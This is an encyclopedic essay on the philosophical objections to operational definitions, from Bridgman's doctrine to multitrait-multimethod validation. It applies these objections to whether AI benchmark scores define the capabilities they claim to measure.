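# Philosophical objections to operational definitions of scientific concepts

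## What an operational definition is

An operational definition gives the meaning of a term by stating a procedure for measuring or detecting what the term names. An operational definition of "length" might describe how to measure an object with a ruler. In an experiment on rats, a researcher might define "hunger" as the number of hours since the animal last ate. Operationism, also called operationalism, is the view that scientific concepts should have definitions of this kind and mean nothing beyond them. The American physicist Percy Bridgman (1882–1961) gave the classic statement of this view in 1927. Psychologists took it up in the 1930s, but by mid-century most philosophers of science had turned against it.

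Operational definitions remain attractive wherever people need to measure something but cannot agree on what it is. In artificial intelligence, for example, researchers and companies describe what their models can do by quoting scores on standard tests, and it is tempting to define each ability by its test score.

### Bridgman's proposal

Bridgman (1927) argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", and he called the concept and the operations "synonymous". To find the length of a house lot, for example, someone lays a measuring rod along it with one end at the boundary, marks where the other end falls, slides the rod forward to the mark, and repeats. The length is the number of times the rod is laid down. A full description would also specify, among other conditions, that the rod is at its standard temperature, that it is not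 a magnet, and that no electrical force acts on it. Bridgman held that once the operations are fully specified, so is the concept. He accepted that a ruler and a surveyor's light beam therefore give, strictly speaking, two concepts of length.

Bridgman used the word "operation" broadly. He counted mental operations, such as a mathematician's working out whether a collection of magnitudes is continuous, and later added "paper-and-pencil" operations, such as calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes the physicist Henry Margenau, who objected that the view becomes trivial if symbolic and mental steps count as operations and too restrictive if only laboratory procedures do.

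Bridgman wanted to get rid of definition by properties. Newton had described absolute time as something that flows equably "without regard to anything external". Bridgman objected that listing properties gives no assurance that anything in nature has them. He then asked how anyone would find the absolute time of an event, and answered that every method of timing is relative. He concluded that absolute time is meaningless, a stronger verdict than that it does not exist. He insisted that he was reporting nothing new about nature, only drawing out what the procedures for measuring time already involve.

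He credited this way of thinking to Einstein, whose theory of special relativity (1905) had overturned Newton's account of time. In *Relativity*, a popular exposition, Einstein (1921) asks the reader to suppose that lightning has struck a railway embankment at two distant points, A and B, and that someone calls the strokes simultaneous. For the physicist, he writes, the concept of simultaneity does not exist until there is some way of discovering whether it applies in an actual case. He therefore rejects the natural reply that the statement's meaning is clear and only the checking is difficult. He then describes a test in which an observer stands at the midpoint M of the line AB, with two mirrors set at right angles to show both places at once. If the observer sees the flashes together, the strokes were simultaneous.

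An objector can point out that this definition works only if light travels from A to M as fast as from B to M, and that nobody can check the two speeds without already having a way to measure time. The definition then seems circular. Einstein replies that the equal travel times are a stipulation he is free to make in order to arrive at a definition, not a hypothesis about light.

Observers in motion relative to one another can each follow the procedure correctly and still disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. Physicists had assumed that simultaneity depended only on the two events. Bridgman thought that anyone who had asked for the procedure beforehand would have noticed that it involves the observer, and would at least have allowed for the possibility of what Einstein found. He wanted to spare physicists another such shock and, as he put it, "render unnecessary the services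 of the unborn Einsteins". Bridgman inferred the operational doctrine from what Einstein did, and admitted that Einstein never states it.

A second prompt came from Bridgman's own field, the behaviour of matter under very high pressure, for which he won the Nobel Prize in 1946. When he started, the practical limit was about 3,000 kilograms per square centimetre, or roughly 3,000 atmospheres. Lindh (1946), in *Award ceremony speech*, credited him with extending the range to 100,000 and with reaching more than 400,000 in some cases. The known gauges broke down at such pressures, so physicists had no ready way to say how high the pressure was.

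Bridgman had to build his pressure scale in stages. According to Kemble and Birch's *Percy Williams Bridgman* (1970), he seems to have cared first about an adequate scale and only afterwards about records. He developed a type of gauge that the French physicist Amagat had used, in which a freely moving piston balances the pressure of the fluid. He then used an improved version to calibrate a handier gauge, a coil of manganin wire whose electrical resistance changes with pressure. An earlier researcher had found that this change was linear up to 4,200 atmospheres, and Bridgman showed that it stays linear to at least 12,000 kilograms per square centimetre. For routine calibration he used the pressure at which mercury melts at 0°C as a fixed point, much as makers of thermometers use the freezing point of water. Each extension of the scale to higher pressures needed a new procedure, which was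 tied to the previous one over the range where both worked.

How much this laboratory work contributed to the doctrine is partly guesswork. The 1927 book opens with an argument from relativity, and the link to the laboratory comes from Kemble and Birch, who say that the original meaning of "operational" must have been close to what Bridgman did every day with his pumps and gauges. Their guess is a good one, because Bridgman had spent twenty years giving "pressure" a meaning at 12,000 atmospheres and was unlikely to assume that a word automatically keeps its meaning under new conditions.

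### Three claims that go by one name

Critics and defenders of operationism often talk past each other because the word covers at least three different claims:

- (a) The procedure is the whole meaning of the term.
- (b) A term without a procedure is meaningless.
- (c) A scientist should always state the procedure used.

The synonymy thesis is claim (a). Bridgman also explicitly asserted (b), that if a question has meaning, there must be operations that would answer it. His example was a puzzle from the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who had wondered whether the absolute scale of everything might be changing as the solar system moves through space. If everything changes in the same proportion, the rulers change too, so no measurement with rulers could reveal the change. Bridgman concluded that the question, as asked, is meaningless. He suspected that many questions in philosophy and about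 society would turn out to be meaningless for the same reason.

Claim (a) implies (b), since a term whose whole meaning is its procedure has no meaning without that procedure. But (b) does not imply (a), because someone might think that a word needs some connection to a test to have meaning, and still think that it means more than the test. Accepting (c) does not commit anyone to (a) or (b). For example, a nurse who writes "38.9, oral thermometer, three minutes" tells the doctor how she got the number without claiming that a fever is a number on a thermometer.

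In practice, people switch between these claims without noticing. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992) describes how psychology students learn to use operational definitions. They want to study anger but cannot measure it directly, so they measure loudness of voice or blood pressure and call that the operational definition of anger. Green thinks most of them still believe that anger is a real psychological state for which blood pressure is only indirect evidence. If he is right, they use the vocabulary of (a) while following the advice of (c).

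Some supporters of operationism have deliberately read it in this modest way. According to the philosopher Uljana Feest, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more sophisticated operationists in psychology used their definitions to specify, partially and provisionally, which observable signs they would accept as indicating the thing they were studying. They never took these definitions to give full and fixed meanings. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner even wrote, in a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, that the claim of synonymy "cannot be taken literally". Green, a firm opponent, also accepts (c), calling it in *Operationism again* a useful "rule of thumb" for experimenters while maintaining that the literal thesis fails.

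Most of the standard objections attack (a) or (b) but not (c), so an operationist can always fall back on (c). Claim (c) is sound advice about how to write up an experiment, but it contains no theory of what scientific words mean. An operationist who defends only (c) has therefore given up the position that the critics were attacking.

In 1938 Bridgman himself conceded that the synonymy claim was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". At a symposium in 1953 he disowned the doctrine others had built on his book, saying that he had "created a Frankenstein" and that he abhorred the word "operationalism".

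### Benchmarks, scores and capabilities

Psychology had a similar slogan before Bridgman's book. In 1923, Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test". He called this definition narrow and meant it as a starting point until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. The question of whether intelligence is what the tests test now comes up most often with tests of AI models.

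A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of running a model on them and scoring the results. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists similar components: curated datasets, specific tasks and success metrics chosen in advance. The score is the number a model gets on the benchmark. A capability is something a model can do, such as translating from Finnish or reasoning mathematically. People who attribute a capability to a model usually mean that it can do more than the tasks on the test.

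People often move from a score to a claim about capability without saying so. Suppose a model answers 430 of 500 mathematical problems correctly. A table records 86 percent, a summary calls the model strong at mathematical reasoning, and a school then relies on it for problems that appeared on no test. Each step makes a broader claim from the same evidence. The steps depend on what *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) calls an assumption of transferability, that performance on the benchmark justifies a conclusion about the broader capability. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluation needs an explicit theory of capability, treats the move from score to capability as an inference and says evaluators should state its assumptions and model its uncertainties.

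A score-defined capability is a capability defined as nothing more than a model's score on a stated benchmark. An operationist who defines capabilities this way can avoid having to infer them from scores.

An invented example makes this easier to examine. Benchmark W consists of 500 mathematical word problems and an answer key. A typical problem says that a tank holds 240 litres and drains at 8 litres a minute, and asks how many minutes pass before it is half empty; the key has 15. Every model receives each problem once, inside the same fixed prompt, and a short program compares the model's final answer with the key. The score is a simple share:

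score on W = (number of answers that match the key) / 500

A full statement of the procedure would also settle whether "fifteen" matches "15", and what happens when a model gives two answers. These are the counterparts of the temperature of Bridgman's rod. With all of that in place, the operational definition reads:

> A model's mathematical reasoning is its score on W.

Under claim (a), the sentence means that mathematical reasoning is nothing more than the share of matching answers. Claim (b) would add that asking whether a model reasons mathematically is meaningless unless the person asking has W or some other procedure in mind. Claim (c) requires only that anyone who reports 0.86 also report the problems, the prompt and the answer key.

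Probably few AI researchers would accept the definition as it stands, but their practice can come close to it for lack of an alternative. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. More than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of the concept they were supposed to measure, or no definition at all. When a benchmark's designers have not said what they mean by "reasoning", the only definite thing a reader has is the score.

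The definition also has advantages. It is public, because anyone who has the files and access to the model can rerun W and check the number without trusting an expert's impression of how clever the answers sounded. (Psychologists valued operations for this reason, but Bridgman would not have made much of it, since he thought of science as essentially private.) It is also precise. The difference between 0.86 and 0.84 is ten problems, whereas nobody can say how far "reasons well" is from "reasons fairly well". Current methodology also values precision. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) includes a rubric for grading definitions of concepts, which gives its top mark to definitions in precise language, with observable properties that evaluators can turn into datasets, annotation tools or metrics.

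But an evaluator needs only (c) to get publicity and precision. Publishing the prompt and the key secures both, whatever anyone believes about the nature of reasoning. The remaining attraction, a way to settle or dissolve disputes, does need the stronger claims, and it may be the one people feel most. Two observers can agree about every answer a model gave on W and still argue over whether it "really" reasons or merely imitates reasoning. The operationist asks each of them for a procedure whose result would decide the matter. If either can supply one, they have an experiment to run. If neither can, then by (b) they were never disagreeing about anything, and they can stop arguing. Bridgman hoped for this effect on conversation in general, though he warned that anyone who practised it would become "universally unpopular" for demanding the meaning of the simplest terms.

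## Does each procedure define its own concept?

A carpenter, a surveyor and an astronomer use three different procedures to find a length. Under claim (a), a procedure is the whole meaning of a term, so the three do not share a concept of length. Most critics of operationism have found this result absurd, but Bridgman thought it was correct.

The argument has four steps:

1. The meaning of a term is the procedure for applying it.
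2. Two different procedures therefore give two different meanings. (If one concept were identical with both procedures, the procedures would have to be identical with each other.)
3. Scientists use many procedures for length and many for temperature, so they have many concepts of each.
4. People can always invent another procedure, so the number of concepts has no limit.

Bridgman asserted the first two steps outright and worked through the third for length. He demanded a unique set of operations for each concept, since a word defined by two sets is ambiguous, and he wrote that "strictly there should be a separate name" for each set. In one of his examples, a surveyor measures a base line with a tape, sights distant points from both ends, and calculates the other distances from the angles. The calculation assumes that light travels in straight lines and that Euclid's geometry holds for beams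 of light. Bridgman called length found this way "optical" and length measured with a rod "tactual". Nobody can compare the two for the stars. He held that saying a star is 100,000 light years away is an entirely different kind of statement from saying a goal post is 100 metres away.

Bridgman did allow different procedures to share a name if they give the same numbers, within experimental error, wherever both can be carried out. Measurements with a rod and with a theodolite (the surveyor's instrument for measuring angles) meet this condition, so surveyors may go on calling both results "length". But he regarded the shared name as a convenience, and he warned that finer measurements might one day show that the two procedures give different results.

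His discussion of moving objects shows why he worried. To measure a moving streetcar, a physicist can climb aboard with a metre stick. In Einstein's procedure, two observers on the ground with synchronised clocks mark where the two ends of the car are at the same instant, then measure the distance between the marks. The procedures agree for a car at rest, and nobody could detect a difference at the speed of a streetcar. At 60 percent of the speed of light, Einstein's procedure gives four fifths of the length that the passenger finds. A physicist who had concluded from the agreement at low speeds that there was only one quantity would have been wrong.

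Thermometers give different readings at much more ordinary temperatures. A thermometer maker marks 0 where ice melts and 100 where water boils, then divides the space between into equal steps. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, compares three liquids on such a scale. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. Their readings match at 0 and 100 only because their makers set them that way.

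### The charge of fragmentation

The physicist R. B. Lindsay wrote in *A Critique of Operationalism in Physics* (1937) that cutting concepts off from one another like this "would defeat the very aim of physical science", which he took to be an economical description of experience using as few concepts as possible. The philosopher Carl Hempel made the same complaint in 1966. He predicted a proliferation of concepts that would be "practically unmanageable, but theoretically endless" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

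If each procedure defines its own concept, the number of possible concepts is endless. This is less serious than the damage to scientific laws, since people could also invent endless words, and language survives because they don't. Suppose that physicists have five kinds of thermometer and four kinds of pressure gauge. They now state one law connecting the temperature of a gas with its pressure. A strict operationist would need twenty, one for each pairing of instruments, and could not say that they are all the same law. Each concept would lose what Hempel called its systematic import, its power to enter into general laws.

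Hempel also saw a difficulty in the condition that two procedures can share a name only if their results agree. According to Michigan Tech's *Operationism*, an outline of his argument for students, he pointed out that this requirement amounts to an empirical generalisation. That rod and theodolite give the same result is a fact about the world, which further measurement could refute. An operationist who includes both procedures in the definition of "length" has therefore included a law of nature in what was supposed to state only the word's meaning. To keep laws out of definitions, he has to define a separate concept for each procedure.

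A natural reply is that one procedure defines the term and the others measure the same quantity indirectly. In an encyclopedia article, the philosopher George Schlesinger (1967) gives the example of calculating a pendulum's length from the time of its swing. The operationist will say that a measuring rod defines length, and that the pendulum calculation only uses a law about length as already defined. Schlesinger thinks this reply works tolerably for length but is much harder to maintain for temperature, where a column of mercury and the electrical resistance of a platinum wire have about equal claims to be the defining measure. The reply also fails where the defining procedure cannot be carried out. No one can lay a rod to a star, so if the rod alone defines length, the star has no distance for astronomers to measure.

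### Which details belong to the procedure?

So far it has been easy to tell whether there is one procedure or two. But the strict operationist needs a rule for deciding this, because the number of concepts depends on the number of procedures.

Bridgman acknowledged the problem. A full description of measuring with a rod, he wrote, would have to include the path the rod takes from one position to the next, and its speed and acceleration on the way. Nobody records these, because experience so far suggests that they make no difference. For the moving streetcar, he asked in earnest whether the physicist should run up from behind and jump on with the rod, or wait for the car to pick him up from in front. He held that physicists may not dismiss any feature of a situation as irrelevant, however trivial it looks, until an experiment has shown that it has no effect.

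Taken literally, this rule gives every measurement its own concept. If every feature of the situation belongs to the procedure, including the room, the hour and the person holding the rod, then no one ever carries out the same procedure twice. Bridgman was even inclined to count the person, since he refused to treat someone else's report of an operation as equivalent to performing it himself. A surveyor who measured a plot of land on Monday and again on Tuesday would not be checking Monday's result, because she would be measuring something else.

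Operationists will want to say that two procedures differ only if they differ in details that affect the result. This rule is sensible, and laboratories follow it. To apply it, though, someone has to vary a detail and compare the two readings. She must either treat them as readings of one quantity before she has established that the two variants are one procedure, or say that two variants are the same procedure whenever their results agree. Strict operationists can only take the second option, so they must rely entirely on agreement between results.

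### Agreement within a margin

No two sets of measurements agree exactly, so "agree" has to mean "agree within some margin". Agreement within a margin cannot serve as identity.

Take three versions of benchmark W, with the same 500 problems and the same key. The plain version uses the original prompt. The worked version adds a request to show the working, and the coached version also puts two solved examples before each problem. One model scores 70 percent on the plain version, 72 on the worked version and 74 on the coached version. Suppose that evaluators count scores within 3 points of each other as agreeing:

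- plain and worked: 72 − 70 = 2, so they agree;
- worked and coached: 74 − 72 = 2, so they agree;
- plain and coached: 74 − 70 = 4, so they do not agree.

If any two procedures that agree defined the same concept, then the plain and worked procedures would define the same concept, and so would worked and coached. Because identity is transitive, plain and coached would then define the same concept too. But the 3-point rule implies that they define different concepts, so the rule contradicts itself.

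An operationist might tighten the margin to 1 point, but the three versions would then again define three separate concepts. He might instead group any versions linked by a chain of agreements under one concept, but then a long enough series of small changes to the prompt could link a version on which the model scores 70 to one on which it scores 95. Or he might choose a standard version and include any version with a score within 3 points of it. The number of concepts would then depend on which version he happens to pick, since the worked version as standard would include all three, while the plain version would exclude the coached one.

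Working scientists do not face this puzzle, because they treat agreement between measurements as evidence. When two thermometers differ by a fifth of a degree, a physicist supposes that there is a true temperature and that both readings may be slightly off from it. Someone who holds claim (a) cannot suppose this, because on that view there is no temperature beyond the readings.

Bridgman escapes the contradiction because he never said that agreement turns two concepts into one. In his view, agreement only excuses using one word for both, and a loosely used word can have borderline cases without contradiction. But this still leaves him with as many concepts as procedures, so he has no answer to Lindsay and Hempel on this point.

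### Unity as something to be shown

Bridgman's supporters can fairly answer that the critics have assumed what they ought to prove. As Chang's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on operationalism presents the dispute, the critics start from the belief that there is one thing called length and ask how so many procedures can all measure it, whereas Bridgman started with the procedures. The procedures may all measure one aspect of reality, but that has to be demonstrated, and a demonstration requires at least that they agree where more than one of them can be used.

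Chang's best case is Josiah Wedgwood, an eighteenth-century potter who wanted to measure the temperature of his kilns, which were hot enough to vaporise mercury and melt glass. He noticed that clay shrinks in great heat, and built a scale on the shrinkage, with zero at red heat. Mercury boils below red heat, so his scale did not overlap with the mercury scale. When people asked for his results in Fahrenheit, he linked the two scales through the expansion of silver, which he could measure at the top of the mercury scale and the bottom of his own. He calculated that his air furnace reached 21,877°F.

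The chemist John Daniell did not believe such figures. He objected that anyone who has worked with silver crucibles knows that silver melts soon after it reaches a bright red heat, and that the extra fuel and draught needed to melt it could not justify the enormous gap between the two temperatures in Wedgwood's figures. Daniell relied on what people do with fires and crucibles, and on rough expectations such as that more fuel gives more heat, rather than on a rival thermometer. Chang concludes that operations other than measurement can extend a concept to new conditions, so operationism need not fragment science. He adds that things other than theory can also connect two procedures.

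This is a good defence of caution, but it does not justify claim (a). If "temperature" means the reading on a mercury thermometer, no experience with crucibles could show that shrinking clay measures the same quantity, because the two procedures would still define different concepts. Daniell's objection makes sense only if "temperature" already meant something more than a reading. Bridgman partly admitted this in the 1927 book. Discussing quantities that nobody observes directly, such as the stress inside a solid body, he said that access by several physically distinct operations is "what we mean by the reality of things not given directly by experience". Yet in the same book he called for a unique set of operations for each concept. Chang suspects that Bridgman's position on such concepts was not entirely consistent, and he seems to be right.

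### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Psychologists turned the second of these thoughts into a method. By the 1950s some of them wanted several operational definitions for each attribute, an approach that became known as multiple operationism. Its best-known statement is Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They quoted Bridgman's sentence about separate names and said they were departing from it. They argued that a single procedure is always open to many interpretations. People's scores on any test depend on both the trait it is meant to capture and the method used, such as a questionnaire or a rating by colleagues, and a researcher with only one method cannot tell the two influences apart.

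Their remedy is to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and to correlate all the measures with one another. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when people's scores on two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 when the scores have no straight-line relationship. In the invented example below, a school measures arithmetic and vocabulary by written tests and by teachers' ratings. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which are each measure's correlation with a repetition of itself.

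| | Arithmetic, test | Vocabulary, test | Arithmetic, rating | Vocabulary, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, test | (0.90) | | | |
| Vocabulary, test | 0.40 | (0.88) | | |
| Arithmetic, rating | 0.65 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Vocabulary, rating | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.45 | (0.82) |

The first figures to check are 0.65 and 0.60, which relate measures of the same trait by different methods. Campbell and Fiske require these to be clearly above zero and to exceed 0.20 and 0.22, where the measures share neither trait nor method. A stricter requirement is that they also exceed 0.40 and 0.45, where different traits share a method. This table meets all three requirements. A fourth, that the traits relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, is meaningful only with three or more traits. If 0.40 and 0.65 changed places, the school would learn more from the arithmetic test about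 how children do on written tests than about their arithmetic.

Most of the published results that Campbell and Fiske reviewed were like that. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's courtesy as rated by their classmates correlated at only 0.13 with their courtesy on a word-association test, while courtesy and honesty, both rated by classmates, correlated at 0.74. A 1937 study measured hunger and thirst in rats with an activity wheel and an obstruction box. Hunger on the wheel correlated at 0.48 with hunger in the box and at 0.87 with thirst on the wheel, which is about as high as the wheel measures' own reliability. Many psychologists of the time would have defined "hunger" operationally by one apparatus or the other without suspecting how much the choice mattered.

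The method can also produce evidence against a concept. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike examined a test of social intelligence alongside a test of general mental alertness. Three parts of the social intelligence test correlated with each other at 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31, lower than they correlated with the alertness subtests that used similar material. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data did not support social intelligence as a separate trait. So multiple operationism requires researchers to show that different procedures measure the same thing, as Bridgman wanted.

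It has two weaknesses as a replacement for the old doctrine. One is that somebody has to decide what counts as trait and what as method. Campbell and Fiske rearranged Thorndike's figures with memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, and with social and abstract content as the methods. Comprehension and vocabulary then showed some validity, on exactly the same correlations. The other is that the problem of transitivity comes back. Suppose that measure A correlates at 0.7 with B, and B at 0.7 with C. The correlation between A and C can still be as low as

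0.7 × 0.7 − (1 − 0.7²) = −0.02,

which is to say that A and C may have nothing to do with each other. A high correlation therefore cannot define sameness of concept any more than a 3-point margin can.

Campbell and Fiske asked for "some convergence, not complete congruence" among independent measures of a trait, and took the trait to be whatever those measures distinctively have in common. This is a good working rule, but adopting it means giving up claim (a), because what several procedures have in common is not itself a procedure.

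### Fifty-six benchmarks

AI evaluators have recently begun to run the same kind of check. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety. They grouped benchmarks that claim to measure similar things under a common label, four for capabilities and seven for safety, and then compared the model rankings from each pair of benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four on which small differences in format had distorted the rankings, leaving 48.

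Safety benchmarks often disagreed with others under the same label. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations were near zero or negative. Bridgman would have advised using a separate name for what each benchmark measures, and that advice looks sound here, at least until someone can say what "bias" covers. Desai and colleagues caution that such concepts may have several dimensions, in which case weak agreement need not mean the tests are bad. Among capability benchmarks, those labelled "reasoning" agreed well with each other, but they often agreed just as well with those labelled "knowledge". If agreement were enough to show that two tests measure the same concept, we would have to merge reasoning and knowledge, which hardly anyone thinks are the same. A general ability that raises scores on all the benchmarks may explain this pattern, but the analysis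 did not separate it out.

The rats' activity wheel has a counterpart here too. For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues tested whether a shared label or a shared scoring format better predicted how closely two benchmarks correlate. Format was the better predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for the label. One bias benchmark, BBQ, grouped with the reasoning benchmarks when scored for accuracy. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it through prejudice or bad reasoning.

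Small details of the procedure also matter. Desai and colleagues gave the models no solved examples, whereas HELM, an older collection of results, had used a few. On ten benchmarks that both had run, the two sets of rankings correlated at 0.74 on average. On the four with distorted rankings, where a program checks a freely written answer for an exact match, the average was 0.25. Only three models appeared in both collections, so these averages are rough, and they compare the order of the models, not changes in their scores. Benchmark W also checks for exact matches, so a model that writes "15 minutes" where the key has "15" may lose the point. An operationist who defines mathematical reasoning by W has to decide whether matching the key's format is part of the concept.

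### Passing the tests and getting merged

Evaluators of programming ability now have two quite different procedures. The older one runs a model's code against hidden tests, automatic checks the model has not seen. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) proposed asking instead whether a project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes go in, would accept ("merge") the code. The version described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* keeps hidden tests but adds a maintainer's list of criteria, including style and the project's conventions. A change that works but ignores those conventions can pass the tests and still be turned down.

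In October, Cognition released *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version of its benchmark with larger tasks and stricter criteria. A solution now scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as blocking. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6 percent on version 1.1 to 45.5 on version 2.0. SWE-2 fell from 50.0 to 23.9, and went from third to last among the six models compared. Bridgman would have approved of the version numbers, since they give separate procedures separate names. But the scores don't show whether passing tests and satisfying a maintainer are two abilities or one, because the tasks and the criteria changed together. To find out, someone could grade the same solutions by tests alone and by the maintainer's other criteria alone, for two kinds of work such as security fixes and performance improvements. That would give the four measures that Campbell and Fiske's matrix needs.

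## Why an operational definition cannot be wrong

If a procedure defines a concept, nobody can sensibly ask whether the procedure measures that concept correctly. The philosopher Donald Gillies pressed this objection in 1972. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his point, extreme operationism makes every method of measurement automatically valid, by convention or even by tautology. (A method is valid, in the ordinary sense, if it measures what its users think it measures.)

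Write T for a term and P for the procedure that defines it. Then:

1. "Does P measure T correctly?" asks whether the result of P equals T.
2. By claim (a), T is the result of P.
3. The question therefore asks whether the result of P equals the result of P, and the answer is yes.

The argument works for any P. Suppose a psychologist defines honesty as a person's height in centimetres. The definition is silly, but it cannot be inaccurate, because under it a tape measure measures honesty perfectly.

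If a concept T is defined as whatever procedure P measures, no other procedure can measure T more accurately. A second procedure, Q, that always gives the same result as P is no more accurate than P. If Q sometimes gives a different result, then in those cases it is not measuring T.

An operationist can still admit some mistakes. A nurse who takes the thermometer out after ten seconds instead of three minutes has not carried out the procedure, so she can be wrong about its result. But if she follows the procedure exactly, the operationist cannot say that it gave the wrong temperature.

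A defender of operational definitions may answer that no definition can be wrong. No research could show that a bachelor is married, for example. From 1889 to 1960, physicists defined the metre as the distance between two marks on a metal bar in a vault near Paris, so no one could have discovered that the bar was two millimetres short of a metre. This is a fair point about units, but the definition only settled which length counts as one metre. Physicists could still ask whether the bar expanded in the heat or had shrunk since it was made, and for that they needed a concept of length that did not come from the bar.

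An operational definition's immunity from error does damage when the definition is poor. The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed to define a rat's demand for food by the number of times it would cross an electrified grid to reach some. In Tolman's results, which Green quotes, the crossings increased for the first 48 hours without food, stayed at about the same maximum until 96 hours, and then fell. If crossings define hunger, a rat that has not eaten for four days starts to become less hungry. Green gives the obvious explanation that the rat is running as much as it can after 48 hours and is weak from hunger by 96 hours. But this explanation implies that crossings stop measuring hunger correctly after two days, which is impossible if they define it.

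### The hand and the thermometer, the teacher and the test

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes two cases in which people first trusted a new measure because it agreed with an old one, and later trusted it over the old one.

The idea of temperature arose because some objects feel hotter than others. Nothing about a column of mercury suggests heat, but people found that its expansion roughly followed felt warmth. Observers also agreed well about its readings and found more regularity when they used it. Samples of one material melt at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rises almost linearly with the reading. Later, the kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of particles too small to see, explained the link between the mercury and heat. By then people already trusted the thermometer over touch. When a metal door handle feels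 colder than the wooden door but the thermometer gives the same reading for both, people conclude that their sense of touch is wrong.

An operationist cannot describe this as a correction. While "temperature" meant felt warmth, the handle really was colder than the door. Once it meant the mercury reading, the hand was measuring something else. At neither time was the hand mistaken about temperature. Cronbach and Meehl, who call this lifting ourselves "by our bootstraps", can say that it was mistaken. In their account people start with a vague concept, and keep it while they change their minds about which observations to trust. (How physicists chose between rival thermometers, with no agreed standard to check them against, is a further problem.)

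The other case is the intelligence scale that the French psychologist Alfred Binet introduced in 1905. Psychologists first valued it because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. Without that agreement they would have discarded it, as they had discarded reaction time. By 1955 they trusted the test more than the teachers. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a child with an IQ of 135 whose three teachers all complain that he is stupid. If nobody can find an error in the testing, psychologists accept the score and look for whatever is holding back his schoolwork or distorting the teachers' judgment, such as his personality or study skills.

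Binet's test is a weaker example than the thermometer. Cronbach and Meehl list four reasons for trusting mercury, but for the test they mostly describe how psychologists' practice had changed. Psychologists had nothing like the kinetic theory to explain why the test should track intelligence better than a teacher who sees the child every day. Perhaps they had just got used to the test. But a critic who says so is accusing them of trusting the wrong measure, which makes sense only if intelligence is something more than test scores or teachers' judgments.

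### A new test for dreaming

In the 1950s, sleep researchers found that people woken during periods of rapid eye movement usually reported a dream, while people woken at other times seldom did. Some researchers proposed using the eye movements to tell when people dream and for how long. The philosopher Norman Malcolm objected in *Dreaming* (1959). He followed Wittgenstein rather than Bridgman, but his argument gives operationists some support. Malcolm held that a person's report on waking settles whether that person has dreamt. If physiologists used eye movements to settle it instead, they would be introducing a new concept under an old word. They might then have to tell a man that he had dreamt when he woke up sure that he had not, and Malcolm thought the existing concept did not allow this.

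Hilary Putnam replied in *Dreaming and "Depth Grammar"* (1962) that scientists can discover better tests for something people were already talking about. Doctors may at first recognise a disease such as multiple sclerosis only by its symptoms. If they later discover its cause, they can find the disease in someone who has no symptoms yet, and can find that someone with all the usual symptoms has something else. They would still mean the same thing by the disease's name. In the same way, a physiological test might fit people's reports and a theory of sleep so well that researchers could reasonably say that a sleeper had dreamt and forgotten the dream.

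Putnam has the stronger argument. People already say that they must have dreamt something but cannot remember what, so the ordinary concept allows for dreams that nobody reports. Later research also supports him. Researchers found that people woken outside periods of rapid eye movement also reported dreams, and concluded that the eye movements were an imperfect sign of dreaming. If the eye-movement test had defined a new concept, no waking report could have counted against it.

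### Replaced or corrected?

In 1945 *Psychological Review* held a symposium on operationism. Its editor asked the contributors, who included Bridgman, whether some operations are better than others, and what improving a test could mean if there is no criterion outside the test. According to Green's summary, Bridgman preferred to call operations "useful" or "non-useful". He saw the first operation as only the start of a "process of spiral approximation".

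His remark about usefulness contains the operationist's best reply. Scientists replace one measure with a more convenient one, much as a country might replace miles with kilometres, and the old measure was never wrong. (The remark about approximation is harder for an operationist to use, since an approximation has to approximate something.)

The reply depends on what "more convenient" means. It cannot just mean cheaper or quicker, because a hand is free and always available. Nor can it mean that observers agree and results repeat, because a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees would meet both conditions. A more promising idea is that the readings should enter into simple laws, as mercury readings do with melting points and gas pressure. But the readings of a good weighing scale also enter into simple laws, and nobody has proposed replacing thermometers with scales. The natural explanation is that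 scales do not measure how hot things are, but operationists cannot give it without using the concept they wanted to replace with a procedure.

An operationist can judge a new measure by Bridgman's condition for letting two procedures share a name. The new measure must agree with the old one in most cases, and must give more regular results where the two disagree. As measures of temperature, a stuck thermometer and a weighing scale both fail the first part, while a mercury thermometer passes both. The condition gives a usable meaning to calling one measure "more convenient" than another, without mentioning any real temperature behind the readings. Green argues that calling an electronic watch better than a spring-driven one has no meaning unless there is a time beyond what watches measure. This claim is too strong, because an operationist can point out that electronic watches agree more closely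 with one another.

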